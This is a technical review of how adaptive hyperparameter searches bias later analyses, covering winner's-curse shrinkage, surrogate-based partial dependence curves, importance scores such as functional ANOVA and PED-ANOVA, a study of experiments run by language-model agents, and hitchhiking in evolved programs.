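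Evidence from AI research agents is also mixed. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on data-science competitions. When the agent measured its progress on data splits it chose itself, its average percentile rank was 57 after one day and 56 after three. With fixed, hidden evaluation data, its rank rose from 72 to 76. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the stagnation to lucky splits and faulty evaluation code. They doubt that the agent was overfitting to the validation data, because using unused data to pick the final entry made little difference. Bertran and colleagues also found little overfitting when their agents worked normally. When they gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score no matter what, that score was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

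The simplest remedy for an inflated score is to run the winner again with new seeds and ignore the score that won. Where that costs too much, an analyst can shrink each score towards the average. If true losses vary between configurations with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the noise is 0.02, only a fifth of an observed advantage is likely to be real:

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2 + 0.02^2} = 0.2$$

A configuration that looks 0.05 better than average is then probably about 0.01 better. This is a simple case of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler used in their 2006 paper. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), an overlapping article that the blogger co-wrote, published a year later, also used this method.

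Another approach, cross-fitting, picks the winner on one part of the data and scores it on the rest, then swaps the parts. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that cross-fitting performs best when the options are similar, as they usually are near an optimum.

### What a better analysis can repair

Some of these errors come from the analysis, and a better model removes them. A straight line fitted to the loss against $a$ has an expected slope of zero even when the trials cover the whole range, because the downward slope on one side of the bowl cancels the upward slope on the other. Adding a squared term corrects this by letting the model fit the curve.

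The dependence of each trial on earlier results is less of an obstacle than it seems. Let $x_t$ be the configuration in trial $t$, $y_t$ its result, and $\theta$ the unknown effects of the settings. The probability of the whole record is

$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid \text{earlier trials}) \; p(y_t \mid x_t, \theta)$$

The first factor describes how the program chose the configuration. It doesn't contain $\theta$, so the effects that fit the record best are the same as if someone had fixed all the trials in advance. A regression's estimates therefore approach the true effects as informative trials accumulate, provided the regression has the right form, includes everything that changed, and uses the complete record. In small samples the estimates can still be biased, as in the three-trial example.

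The usual confidence intervals can be wrong when earlier results determine later trials. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) points out that the errors in an ordinary regression's estimates may not follow a bell curve in this case, even in very large samples. The intervals are still valid under a condition from the statisticians Lai and Wei, which roughly requires that the amount of information collected about each effect becomes predictable as trials accumulate. A search may not meet this condition if early luck can lead it to quite different configurations. *Adaptive Linear Estimating Equations* (2023) offers a method whose errors do follow a bell curve in large samples, and it doesn't require knowing the exact rule that chose the trials.

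Other corrections give more weight to results that the program was unlikely to collect. According to *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* (2023), for choices among a fixed set of options, these methods assume that the analyst knows the selection rule and therefore the probability of each choice. If a program always runs its top-scoring candidate, every other candidate has a probability of zero, so there are no results from those candidates to weight.

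Even the right model can't extract much from a narrow window. Suppose an analyst knows that the loss has the form $c + \alpha(a - 0.5)^2 + \beta(b - 0.5)^2$ and wants to estimate $\alpha$, whose true value is 4. With 100 trials and a noise of 0.02, the approximate results are:

| Values of $a$ in the 100 trials | $a$'s share of the variance, without noise | Standard error of the estimate of $\alpha$ |
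|---|---|---|
| All spread over 0–1 | 94% | 0.03 |
| 10 spread over 0–1, 90 within 0.45–0.55 | 77% | 0.06 |
| All within 0.45–0.55 | 0.2% | 2.7 |

Matching the top row's precision would take about a million trials inside the window, while ten well-spread trials achieve most of that precision.

All of these figures depend on the assumed quadratic form. If training instead failed whenever $a$ was above 0.7, each trial inside the window would still have given the same result, so no analysis of those trials could reveal the failures. Of ten opening trials placed at random, about three would have landed above 0.7 and failed.

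## Effect curves drawn from the optimizer's own model

Bayesian optimization fits a model of the loss, called a surrogate, as it searches, so analysts who want to know how a setting affects the loss often use that model instead of fitting a new one. They usually take the surrogate from the end of the search, fix one setting at a series of values, average the predictions over all the other settings, and plot the averages as a curve.

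Standard tuning software draws these plots automatically. scikit-optimize's documentation page *skopt.plots.plot objective* cautions that the plot only estimates the surrogate, which in turn only estimates the true objective. People still read the curves as findings. *Automating Sensor Characterization with Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses them to conclude that three of a sensor's voltages have strong effects, while a fourth voltage and the number of samples per reading have weaker ones.

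### What the curve averages

Let $x_j$ be the setting of interest and $x_{-j}$ all the others. The *partial dependence* of the loss on $x_j$, at a value $v$, is

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(v, X_{-j})\big]$$

The average runs over the other settings, usually drawn uniformly from their ranges. Computing it directly would take a trial for every value of $f$, so the plotted estimate uses the surrogate's prediction $\mu$ and $n$ random draws of the other settings:

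$$\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu\big(v, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)$$

Moosbauer and colleagues used 20 values of $v$ and 1,000 draws, which makes 20,000 predictions. These take minutes at most. Using the real objective instead would require 20,000 training runs.

The curve is a sensible summary if the surrogate is accurate. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that if a setting's effect simply adds to the effects of the others, the curve recovers that effect up to a constant. The curve can also be read causally if the averaged variables block every non-causal route between the setting and the outcome. Searches usually meet that condition because the program sets every value itself, so the main worry is whether $\mu$ is close to $f$.

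### Equal weight for unexplored regions

The draws cover the whole space evenly, but the trials don't. Suppose a search has explored one half of the space thoroughly and put only 5% of its trials in the other half. In this made-up case, adding units to a network lowers the error rate by 0.04 everywhere, but the surrogate has the wrong slope in the half it barely knows:

| | True error rate, few units → many units | Surrogate's prediction |
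|---|---|---|
| Explored half | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| Unexplored half | 0.30 → 0.26 | 0.20 → 0.30 |
| Average, as plotted | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.15 → 0.18 |

The plotted curve rises even though the true error falls in both halves. More draws wouldn't help, because the same surrogate would evaluate them.

The unexplored share grows quickly with the number of settings. If a search concentrates on half the range of each of six other settings, only 1/64 of the draws come from the well-sampled combinations, and the rest come from places with few trials or none. Far from any trial, a Gaussian process's prediction returns to its prior mean, which is often a constant, so these draws tend to either flatten the curve or bend it in the wrong direction.

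Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, derive the general result. The systematic error of the curve at $v$ equals the model's systematic error averaged over the other variables:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}[\mu(v, X_{-j})] - f(v, X_{-j})\Big]$$

The inner expectation is over repeated fits of the model. Using a finite number of draws adds a separate random error, whose variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

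Their simulations used independent random samples instead of search records, but in one of them two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, so some combinations of them hardly ever occurred. A search leaves similar gaps. The true curve for one of these inputs was a straight line with a slope of 1, and its values had a standard deviation of 1. A well-tuned ensemble of decision trees missed this line by about 0.54 with 1,250 data points and still by about 0.42 with 10,000. A model made of smooth main effects and pairwise interactions missed it by only 0.02, but its assumptions happened to suit the true function, and the curve depends on such assumptions where data are missing.

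Some analysts prefer *accumulated local effects*, which add up small predicted changes at points near the data. In the same simulation, the tree ensemble's error on this kind of curve was about 0.05. But the curve measures a different quantity, the effect among combinations that occur in the data, which in a search record are the combinations the optimizer favoured.

### How far the curves go wrong

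Moosbauer and colleagues established the problem for tuning in 2021. They began with a standard test function whose true curves they could compute, in versions with three, five and eight settings, and gave each search 80, 150 or 250 trials. They chose trials using the lower confidence bound, set its exploration weight at several levels between 0.1 and 5, and repeated every search 30 times. The function is a sum of identical terms, one per setting, so the effect of each setting doesn't depend on the values of the others. Any error in a curve therefore came from the surrogate, not from averaging over effects that differ.

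To measure how unevenly a search had spread its trials, they compared the trials with a uniform sample using the *maximum mean discrepancy*. This takes a similarity score $k$ for pairs of points, near 1 for close pairs and near 0 for distant ones, and computes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{trial}, \text{trial})} + \overline{k(\text{uniform}, \text{uniform})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{trial}, \text{uniform})}$$

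where the bars are averages over pairs. The result is near zero if the trials are themselves uniform. With the largest exploration weight, the discrepancy was 0.11 to 0.18, depending on the number of settings. With the smallest it was 0.53 to 0.56. A middling weight already gave 0.42 to 0.51, so an optimizer doesn't have to be especially greedy to leave a lopsided record.

The researchers scored each curve by how probable the true curve was under the estimate and its stated uncertainty. Curves from less biased records scored as more accurate and were also less uncertain.

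Their second experiment tuned seven settings of a neural network on 35 classification datasets, with 200 trials per search and 30 searches per dataset. Real training runs would have taken too much computation, so for each dataset they fitted a random forest to 2,000 randomly chosen configurations and had the optimizer search the forest's predictions. The true curves therefore came from the forest and were exact enough to check the optimizer's surrogate, but how well they describe real training depends on the forest.

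In one search on a dataset called "shuttle", the estimated curve showed the error rising with the maximum number of units per layer, while the true curve fell. Someone who trusted the estimated curve would have made the network smaller, which would have increased the error on average. Moosbauer and colleagues picked this search as an illustration and didn't count how often estimated curves sloped the wrong way.

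### Confidence bands and regional curves

The 2021 study also proposed a repair that needs no new trials. An analyst can use the surrogate's standard deviation $\sigma$ to draw a band around the curve. The exact variance of the average includes the covariance between every pair of predictions. Moosbauer and colleagues mostly used a simpler version that leaves the covariances out:

$$s_j^2(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma^2\big(v, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)$$

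A 95% band then extends $1.96\,s_j(v)$ above and below the curve. The simpler formula never gives a narrower band than the exact one and can give a much wider one. If 1,000 predictions had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the exact formula would give 0.003 and the simpler one 0.1. Errors at neighbouring configurations are usually correlated, so the exact figure tends to be larger than in this example.

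Some plotting software draws a band from the spread of the individual curves being averaged, but this band doesn't measure uncertainty about the average curve. If a surrogate predicts the same loss everywhere because it has learned nothing, the individual curves are identical and the band has zero width.

For "shuttle", the band was wide enough to warn a reader off the rising curve. It gave no hint that the true curve fell. To get something more usable, the researchers split the space into regions by uncertainty. For each draw $i$, the surrogate's variance traces a curve of its own as $v$ changes. The program tries every threshold on every other setting, and keeps the split whose two groups of variance curves are most alike internally, as measured by

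$$\sum_{v}\sum_{i \in \text{group}}\Big(\sigma^2\big(v, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - \overline{\sigma^2}(v)\Big)^2$$

where $\overline{\sigma^2}(v)$ is the group's average variance at $v$. It then splits the groups again in the same way. Each region has a plain description, such as "at most three layers and dropout below 0.4", and gets its own effect curve, averaged over the draws inside it. The program never splits on the plotted setting, so every regional curve still covers that setting's full range.

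In the neural-network study, six splits narrowed the bands in the region containing the best configuration by 31% to 52% on average, depending on the setting, and by 51% to 62% at the best value found. The accuracy score improved by 12% to 25%. For the number of units on the "shuttle" dataset, the band narrowed by 62% and the accuracy score improved by 49%. The accuracy percentages are only a rough guide, because the score is a log-likelihood and has no natural zero.

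A simpler approach, averaging over a neighbourhood of the winner the same size as the region, narrowed the bands by only 8% to 23% and barely changed accuracy. Grouping by uncertainty evidently captures information that distance from the winner doesn't capture.

### What the repair leaves unsolved

Splitting shows where an analyst can trust the curve, but it doesn't make the surrogate more accurate elsewhere. A regional curve for the number of units applies only to networks whose other settings lie in that region. If the settings interact, the effect may be quite different outside the region, where the record still has few trials. The trustworthy regions also tend to be small. In *Improving Accuracy of Interpretability Measures in Hyperparameter Optimization via Bayesian Algorithm Execution*, Moosbauer, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) therefore had the optimizer use some of its trials to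 improve the curves.

Nor do narrower bands always go with better accuracy. On the test function, three splits had these average effects in the region with the best configuration:

| Settings | Spread of trials | Narrower bands | Change in accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fairly even | 14% | 11% better |
| 3 | Highly concentrated | 35% | 2% worse |
| 5 | Fairly even | 15% | 6% better |
| 5 | Highly concentrated | 33% | 2% worse |
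| 8 | Fairly even | 10% | 2% better |
| 8 | Highly concentrated | 20% | 4% better |

The more concentrated searches gained the most apparent confidence, but in two of the three cases they became slightly less accurate. The failures were larger in the neural-network results. On the "helena" dataset, six splits narrowed the bands by 43% on average, while the accuracy score got 20% worse. Even the best setting's score worsened on average. On "connect-4", one setting's score worsened by 84%.

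Splitting further can undo an earlier gain. In one example from the study, two splits improved both measures by 5%, but after six splits the band was no narrower than the original and the accuracy score was 28% worse. Moosbauer and colleagues suggest looking at the plots after each split and stopping when they are good enough. The plots show whether the bands have narrowed, but an analyst would need to know the true curve to tell whether accuracy has fallen.

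The bands also rely on the surrogate being well specified. In a Gaussian process, a function called the kernel encodes how closely the losses at two configurations should be related, and the band's width follows from it. If the kernel assumes a smoother surface than the real one, the band will be too narrow between trials. Moosbauer and colleagues tested surrogates with right and wrong kernels and concluded that the exact variance formula is the more sensitive of the two to a wrong kernel, which is part of their case for the simpler one. (The column headings in their table of results suggest the reverse, but they look swapped, since the wider bands ought to give the steadier scores.)

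Concentrated trials can make this problem worse. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, argue that when the model is locally wrong, repeatedly fitting it and choosing new trials can make it overconfident in the region that guides the next choices. They propose giving the data less weight when prediction errors exceed the model's estimated uncertainty. A method that looks for regions of low uncertainty cannot by itself exclude those where the surrogate's uncertainty is low but its predictions are wrong.

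### Rules, explained proposals and simpler recommendations

Newer methods present the surrogate in other forms. Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2024), in *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*, turn it into rules that pair a range for each setting with a predicted range for the outcome, so that an engineer can see which settings to leave alone. They considered the optimizer's own trials too few and too biased towards good areas to derive the rules from, so they sampled the space uniformly and used the surrogate to predict the outcome at each point. These samples cover the space evenly, but the predictions still come from a model fitted to the biased trials.

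On Chakraborty and colleagues' neural-network tuning problems, between 81% and 100% of the surrogate's predictions fell within the ranges given by the rules. They tested the rules against the surrogate because testing them against real training runs would have taken too much computation. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that when the surrogate fits badly, the rules may describe it accurately but the real system poorly. They expect wide outcome ranges to reveal a bad fit, which again requires the surrogate's uncertainty estimates to be roughly right. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) applies the same condition across the field, treating an explanation of a surrogate as meaningful only where the surrogate is accurate.

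Other work explains why the optimizer proposed a particular trial. *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) divides a candidate's lower confidence bound, $\mu - \kappa\sigma$, among the settings, and splits each share into a part from the prediction and a part from the uncertainty. Suppose $\kappa = 2$ and a high learning rate contributes −0.01 to the predicted loss and 0.05 to the uncertainty. Its share of the bound is −0.11, of which −0.10 is due to uncertainty. The high learning rate helped this candidate's bound mainly by adding uncertainty, so the proposal isn't evidence that high rates work. This explanation is more reliable than an effect curve because the surrogate did determine the choice.

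*BONSAI* (Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) found that Bayesian optimization often pushes settings with negligible effects to the edge of their range, where they look like deliberate choices. Its method starts from the candidate with the best acquisition score and returns settings to their defaults one at a time, as long as the score stays within a chosen tolerance. In tests, the recommendations changed far fewer settings and performed about as well, though choosing each trial took about 1.5 times as long. The remaining changes are easier to review, but which changes count as negligible still depends on the surrogate. The optimizer runs only the simplified configuration, so no trial of the original candidate shows whether the discarded changes mattered.

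## Importance scores computed from search records

An importance score reduces a setting's effect on the outcome to a single number, so that someone tuning 14 settings can see which ones matter. Several different scores go by this name, and they can rank the same settings differently without any of them being wrong. Each score also depends on which trials the search happened to run.

### What the common scores measure

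Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) measures how much of the variation in the objective over the whole search space comes from each setting. It splits the objective into a sum of parts:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

Here $f_0$ is the average over the space, with configurations drawn uniformly. The part $f_j$ is the setting's partial dependence curve minus $f_0$, and $f_{jk}$ is whatever a pair of values adds beyond the two separate effects. Under uniform drawing the parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance $V$. The importance of setting $j$ is its share, $V_j / V$, and each interaction has a share of its own. (Statisticians call these shares Sobol indices and often estimate them from trials designed for the purpose.)

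Analysts usually fit a random forest to the search record and decompose the forest's predictions. Each tree divides the space into boxes and predicts one value per box, so a program can compute the averages exactly by weighting each box's prediction by the box's volume. In *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, van Rijn and Hutter (2018) applied this method to 250,195 runs of common classifiers on 100 datasets. For support vector machines, the most important setting was gamma, which controls how far the influence of each data point reaches, followed by one called complexity. In one version of the classifier, the interaction between the two accounted for more variance than complexity did alone.

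Local importance starts from the winner $x^*$. It holds the other settings at their winning values, varies one across its range, and takes the variance of the result:

$$\mathrm{Var}_v\big[f(v, x^*_{-j})\big]$$

This score is local only in the settings it holds fixed, because the remaining setting still varies over its full range. Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023) therefore don't count it as a local score in *PED-ANOVA*. Their own method uses only configurations that perform well enough to be of interest.

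PED-ANOVA compares two groups of trials, such as the best 10% and the best 1%. If a setting takes much the same values in both, it doesn't help to explain why some good configurations are better than others. Let $\gamma$ be the fraction of trials in the wider group and $\gamma'$ the fraction in the narrower one, and let $p_j$ and $p'_j$ be the distributions of setting $j$ in the two groups. The score is

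$$v_j = \left(\frac{\gamma'}{\gamma}\right)^2 \int \left(\frac{p'_j(v)}{p_j(v)} - 1\right)^2 p_j(v)\,dv$$

The integral is the Pearson divergence, which gives the method its name and is zero when the distributions match. The method takes less than a second for 100,000 trials, whereas Watanabe and colleagues estimate that functional ANOVA would need over a week. It is this fast because it uses only the ranking of the results, not how far apart they are.

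The original method assumes that every setting exists in every configuration. Often some don't. A program that chooses between a neural network and a decision tree has a number of layers to set only if it picks the network. Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026), in *Conditional PED-ANOVA*, show that the original definition then gives the number of layers some of the credit that belongs to the choice of model. Their extension compares values only within each branch $i$ of the search space:

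$$v_j = \left(\frac{\gamma'}{\gamma}\right)^2 \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{\beta_i}\, D_i$$

$D_i$ is the Pearson divergence within the branch, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the branch's shares of the narrower and wider groups. A setting that is inactive in a branch has a divergence of zero there, so that branch adds nothing to the setting's importance score.

### Different rankings of the same settings

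Suppose a search space has ten learning rates and a switch for data augmentation, which makes 20 configurations. The highest learning rate makes training fail and adds 10 to the loss, while the other nine work equally well. Turning augmentation off adds 0.5 to the loss.

| Measure | Learning rate | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance over all 20 configurations | 99% | 1% |
| PED-ANOVA, best nine against all 20 | 10% | 90% |
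| Possible reduction in loss from a default with a safe learning rate and no augmentation | 0 | 0.5 |

The learning rate accounts for most of the variance because one of its ten values is disastrous. It matters little for reaching the top nine configurations, since any of the other nine values can appear there. But all nine of those configurations use augmentation, compared with half of the full set. The first row of the table therefore helps an engineer find what could break the system, while the last row helps with improving a working default.

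Watanabe and colleagues found a similar reversal in a benchmark with 12 settings of an image classifier. The benchmark predicts accuracy using models fitted to earlier training runs, so they could apply PED-ANOVA to all 41 million configurations on a grid. They applied functional ANOVA to samples of 10,000 configurations.

| Setting | Functional ANOVA, whole space | PED-ANOVA, top 10% against whole space | PED-ANOVA, top 1% against top 10% |
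|---|---|---|---|
| Operation in slot 3 of the network's repeated block | 65% | 6% | 6% |
| Network width | 2% | 60% | 9% |
| Automatic data augmentation | 0% | 4% | 28% |

The choice of operation can account for most of the variation over the whole space even if it makes little difference among the best networks. They are therefore too harsh in calling the functional ANOVA ranking a misclassification because the operation hardly mattered for reaching the top 1%. Width changes rank because nearly all of the top 10% used the widest option, so width could explain little of the variation within that group. Anyone who concluded from the last column that width doesn't matter, and made the network narrower, would probably lose accuracy.

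### Shapley values and the optimizer's blind spots

Wever and colleagues build their scores from the Shapley value. Let $\nu(S)$ be a number attached to each subset $S$ of the $n$ settings. The credit for setting $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all settings. This is the average change in $\nu$ when setting $i$ joins the subset, over every order in which the settings could join. The credits always add up to the total change. What they mean depends on the choice of $\nu$, and Wever and colleagues define several versions:

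- For *ablation*, $\nu(S)$ is the score when the settings in $S$ take the winner's values and the rest keep their defaults.
- For *sensitivity*, it is the variance of the score when the settings in $S$ vary at random and the rest stay at their defaults.
- For *tunability*, it is the best score anyone could reach by tuning only the settings in $S$.
- For *optimizer bias*, it is the score a particular optimizer reaches by tuning only the settings in $S$, minus the best score possible with those settings.

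On a benchmark for training a language model, the learning rate accounted for most of the winning configuration's improvement in the ablation version. In the tunability version, the learning rate and the optimizer's momentum had equal scores and a negative interaction. This means the search had tuned the learning rate but could have gained about as much by tuning momentum instead. A reader with only the ablation score might have dismissed momentum as unimportant.

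Made-up numbers show how the optimizer-bias version works. Suppose an optimizer has a fault that stops it from ever changing momentum:

| Settings it may tune | Best possible score | Score it finds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Learning rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Momentum | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.80 | −0.02 |

With both settings available, the optimizer falls only 0.02 short, which most people would accept as a good result. But the momentum row shows that it ignores momentum. The table also has a positive interaction of 0.08, because tuning the learning rate makes up for most of what the optimizer loses by ignoring momentum.

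Wever and colleagues tested the method on two optimizers that they had deliberately limited, and it detected the known fault in each. One optimizer tuned each setting separately, and its shortfalls appeared mainly as interactions. The other could not tune weight decay, and the analysis gave weight decay a clear negative effect. In ordinary use nobody knows the best possible score, so Wever and colleagues substitute the best result from a varied group of optimizers. If every optimizer in the group has the same weakness, the comparison won't reveal it.

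A single search record isn't enough to compute these scores directly. Computing optimizer bias requires a separate search for every subset of settings, or 16,384 searches for 14 settings. Wever and colleagues suggest using a surrogate model to reduce the computation needed for tunability, but the scores are then only as accurate as the surrogate.

### How the choice of trials changes the scores

Functional ANOVA has the same weakness as the effect curves. It covers the whole space evenly, but it uses predictions from a model fitted to the search record. In the earlier example with settings $a$ and $b$, the search tried $a$ only between 0.45 and 0.55. A tree has no data outside that window, so it predicts the same value from each edge of the window to the end of the range. Even a forest that fits the recorded trials perfectly would attribute about 0.1% of the variance to $a$, whose true share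 is 94%.

PED-ANOVA has a different weakness. Its score depends directly on how often the search tried each value, so an option can appear less important because the optimizer used it more consistently. Suppose every configuration in the better half of the results has a certain option switched on. In a random search, the option is on in half of all trials, and the divergence between the better half and the full record is 1. If early trials show that the option helps and the optimizer keeps it on in 90% of its trials, the divergence falls to 0.11. At 99%, it is 0.01.

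Comparing the better half with a uniform distribution, instead of with the full record, brings the divergence back to 1, but it also makes irrelevant settings look important. If an option has no effect but the search left it on in 90% of trials, it will be on in about 90% of the better half too, and its divergence from uniform will be about 0.64.

Watanabe and colleagues recommend comparing with the full record when the trials come from Bayesian optimization. They interpret a high score as a sign that the optimizer focused particularly on the setting. Such a score is useful for understanding the search, but it doesn't measure how the outcome depends on the setting.

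Baba and colleagues show the effect in a toy problem where one setting chooses between a good branch and a bad one. With uniform sampling, that setting's importance peaked when the narrower group was the best 50% of trials. When TPE chose the trials, the peak moved to about 90%, presumably because about 90% of its trials were in the good branch. Baba and colleagues consider this shift desirable because they think the score should reflect the trials the search ran. As a result, two people who study the same system with different optimizers can get different scores from the same formula.

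More trials make importance scores more accurate, though not all equally. Wever and colleagues examined the surrogate of SMAC, the Bayesian optimizer from the earlier benchmark, at several points in a search of about 6,000 trials. The surrogate identified the most important settings early but needed far more trials to learn the interactions correctly, and many searches stop after a few hundred.

### Ten thousand experiments run by two agents

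*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyses 10,469 experiments that two language-model agents, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days to develop models that detect collisions in dashcam videos. The agents chose a backbone (a pretrained network that turns video frames into features), an encoder to combine the features over time, a loss function and training settings. Li appears to have developed Orze, the software that coordinated the experiments, and so has a stake in how capable the agents look.

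The paper's main question is whether such agents really search for architectures or only tune the details of one. To answer it, Li grouped the trials by backbone and encoder and calculated the share of variance between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the result of trial $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the overall average, and $n_g$ and $\bar{y}_g$ are the number of trials and the average result in group $g$. Across 838 trials in 12 groups, architecture explained 94% of the variance. Li then drew ten trials from each of 11 groups, and the share fell to 50%. Even if architecture had no effect, dividing 110 results into 11 groups would explain about 9% of the variance by chance. A standard correction for this lowers the 50% to about 45%.

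The agents decided how many trials each group received, so $n_g$ depends on their preferences as well as on the task. For example, if the average results of two architectures differ by four times the standard deviation within each, architecture explains 80% of the variance when both have the same number of trials. It explains only 43% when one has 95% of the trials, although the difference between the averages is the same.

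Drawing ten trials per group makes the group sizes equal, but the agents still chose which configurations to try within each group. They saw a list of the best results so far, and an automatic process generated variations on promising configurations. Suppose that architecture spreads the results by three points, and that training settings would too if drawn from their full ranges. Architecture's share of the variance is then 50%. If the agents try only sensible training settings, which spread the results by one point, its share rises to 90%.

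Architecture's 94% share of the variance is weak evidence against the suspicion that the agents were mostly tuning, because careful tuning within each architecture would make its results more alike and so increase that share. The balanced comparison is strong evidence that results differed between the architectures the agents tried, but much of that difference seems to come from the backbone alone. Among trials with the leading backbone, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance.

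The agents also visited only 2.4% of the 108,000 combinations of discrete choices, so the figures are weak evidence about the rest. Li trained 172 randomly chosen configurations on the same task, but used them to compare how well the searches performed. A variance analysis of those trials would have given a better estimate of how much architecture matters.

Li did analyse 31 random trials on a second collision dataset, where architecture explained 75% of the variance. However, the reported test statistics imply that the analysis fitted 16 terms for architecture. With only 31 results, 16 terms with no real effect would explain about 53% of the variance on average. Correcting for this reduces the 75% to a little under half.

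Some of the recorded settings had no effect on the code. The agents specified a loss function for each experiment, but the code silently ignored it until somebody fixed the fault late in the project. Because of another fault, the code always averaged features over time, even when the configuration called for a learned weighting. Before these fixes, changing either setting changed only its label in the record. Those trials weren't interventions on the setting, so they can't show its effect, however many values the agents recorded. An importance score near zero for the loss function would have been correct for the program as it ran, but it wouldn't have shown whether the choice of loss function matters.

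Li's main analysis leaves out the trials run before the fixes. Other faults affected how the code evaluated the models, and one contaminated the test data for thousands of experiments. The agents repaired many crashes themselves, but people had to find the faults that silently changed the configurations. An agent that works from configurations and results can't easily notice that a setting does nothing.

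### What tuning tools report

Optuna, a tuning library, now computes importance scores with PED-ANOVA by default, including the extension for conditional settings. In Optuna 4.2.1 the default was functional ANOVA, so the same command can rank the settings of the same search differently after an upgrade. The documentation for the importance function has no warning about records from adaptive searches, and its example uses random search.

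By default, Optuna also scales the scores to add up to 1. A setting with a score of 0.8 may therefore account for most of a large effect or most of a negligible one. If every score is zero before scaling, Optuna gives each setting an equal share, so five settings with no measured importance would each score 0.2.

The experiment-tracking service Weights & Biases has a panel that displays two numbers for each setting. According to its *parameter importance* page, one is the linear correlation between the setting and the outcome. The other comes from a random forest and measures how useful the setting was for predicting the outcome. The page cautions that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation, but it doesn't mention adaptive searches. It also claims that the panel untangles interactions between highly correlated settings, but a random forest can't do that reliably if the search nearly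 always changed two settings together.

A user, styrbjornkall, raised this problem on the company's forum in *Is parameter importance affected by the number of runs in bayesian sweep?*, asking whether the concentration of trials in a Bayesian search affects the scores. The support team replied that a large imbalance "could definitely skew the importance plot", but didn't expect much difference because Bayesian search balances exploration with the use of past results. That reassurance is hard to reconcile with the lopsided records that Moosbauer and colleagues found even at moderate levels of exploration.

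Explanations of these scores can easily omit such caveats. For example, the Kempner Institute's *Weights & Biases* page, a guide for users of Harvard's computing cluster, describes the forest's score as how much a setting "influenced the model's performance".

van Rijn and Hutter checked their scores by running new searches. For each setting, they fixed it at up to ten values spread over its range, tuned all the others, and averaged the results. The worse the average, the more it matters to choose that setting well. They used random search for this step "to avoid any biases", and the results largely agreed with functional ANOVA. Using several fixed values turned out to be essential. In preliminary tests with only one, an important setting could look unimportant simply because the researchers had fixed it at a good value.

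## Evolved programs and the parts that do not matter

Importance scores need a list of settings that the search varied. An evolved program often has no such list, because each round of the search can add, delete or rewrite any part of the code. Selection keeps or discards whole programs, so a useless part can survive in a program that is good for some other reason. Without importance scores, people tend to read the program part by part to learn why it works, and their assumption that each part helps can be wrong.

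### How useless parts survive

This is usually called *hitchhiking*. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest describe it in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, using an artificial problem called a Royal Road function. Each candidate is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block scores eight points if all its bits are 1 and zero otherwise, so the best possible score is 64.

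They expected a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary method that also splices pairs of strings together, to assemble the blocks quickly. It needed 61,334 evaluations on average. A much simpler method, which flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls, needed 6,179.

Hitchhiking was at least part of the reason. When a string completes a block, its copies spread through the population and carry its other bits with them, including 0s that later have to become 1s. If a string with one complete block takes over entirely, every string in the population has the same bit at each of the 64 positions, but only eight of those bits earn any points. Someone who assumed that bits shared by all the survivors were useful would be wrong about the other 56.

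Larger populations, slower selection and more mutation all reduce hitchhiking, because they keep both values present at each position. But mutation also breaks up completed blocks, and selection that is too weak fails to preserve them.

Programs written by language models can pick up useless parts in the same way, because one edit often changes several things. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs in which language models evolved programs for mathematics and competitive programming. About two-thirds of the edits combined at least two kinds of change. For example, one edit to a program for a geometry problem deleted the program's final phase and changed several constants. The score rose by 0.067, but the record doesn't show which change was responsible.

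In the mathematics runs, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting program and had 70% more numerical constants. The competitive programs started out long and hardly grew. In both kinds of run, the search repeatedly restored lines it had deleted. About 30% of the lines added in a typical run had already been deleted from an ancestor of the same program. Based on an appendix, this count appears to include lines that differ only in their numbers or comments. If a line keeps disappearing and returning, its presence in the final program may depend mostly on when the run stopped.

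Pelleriti and colleagues also went back to 36 points where a run had found a new best program, and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score, so most of the score didn't depend on the exact code.

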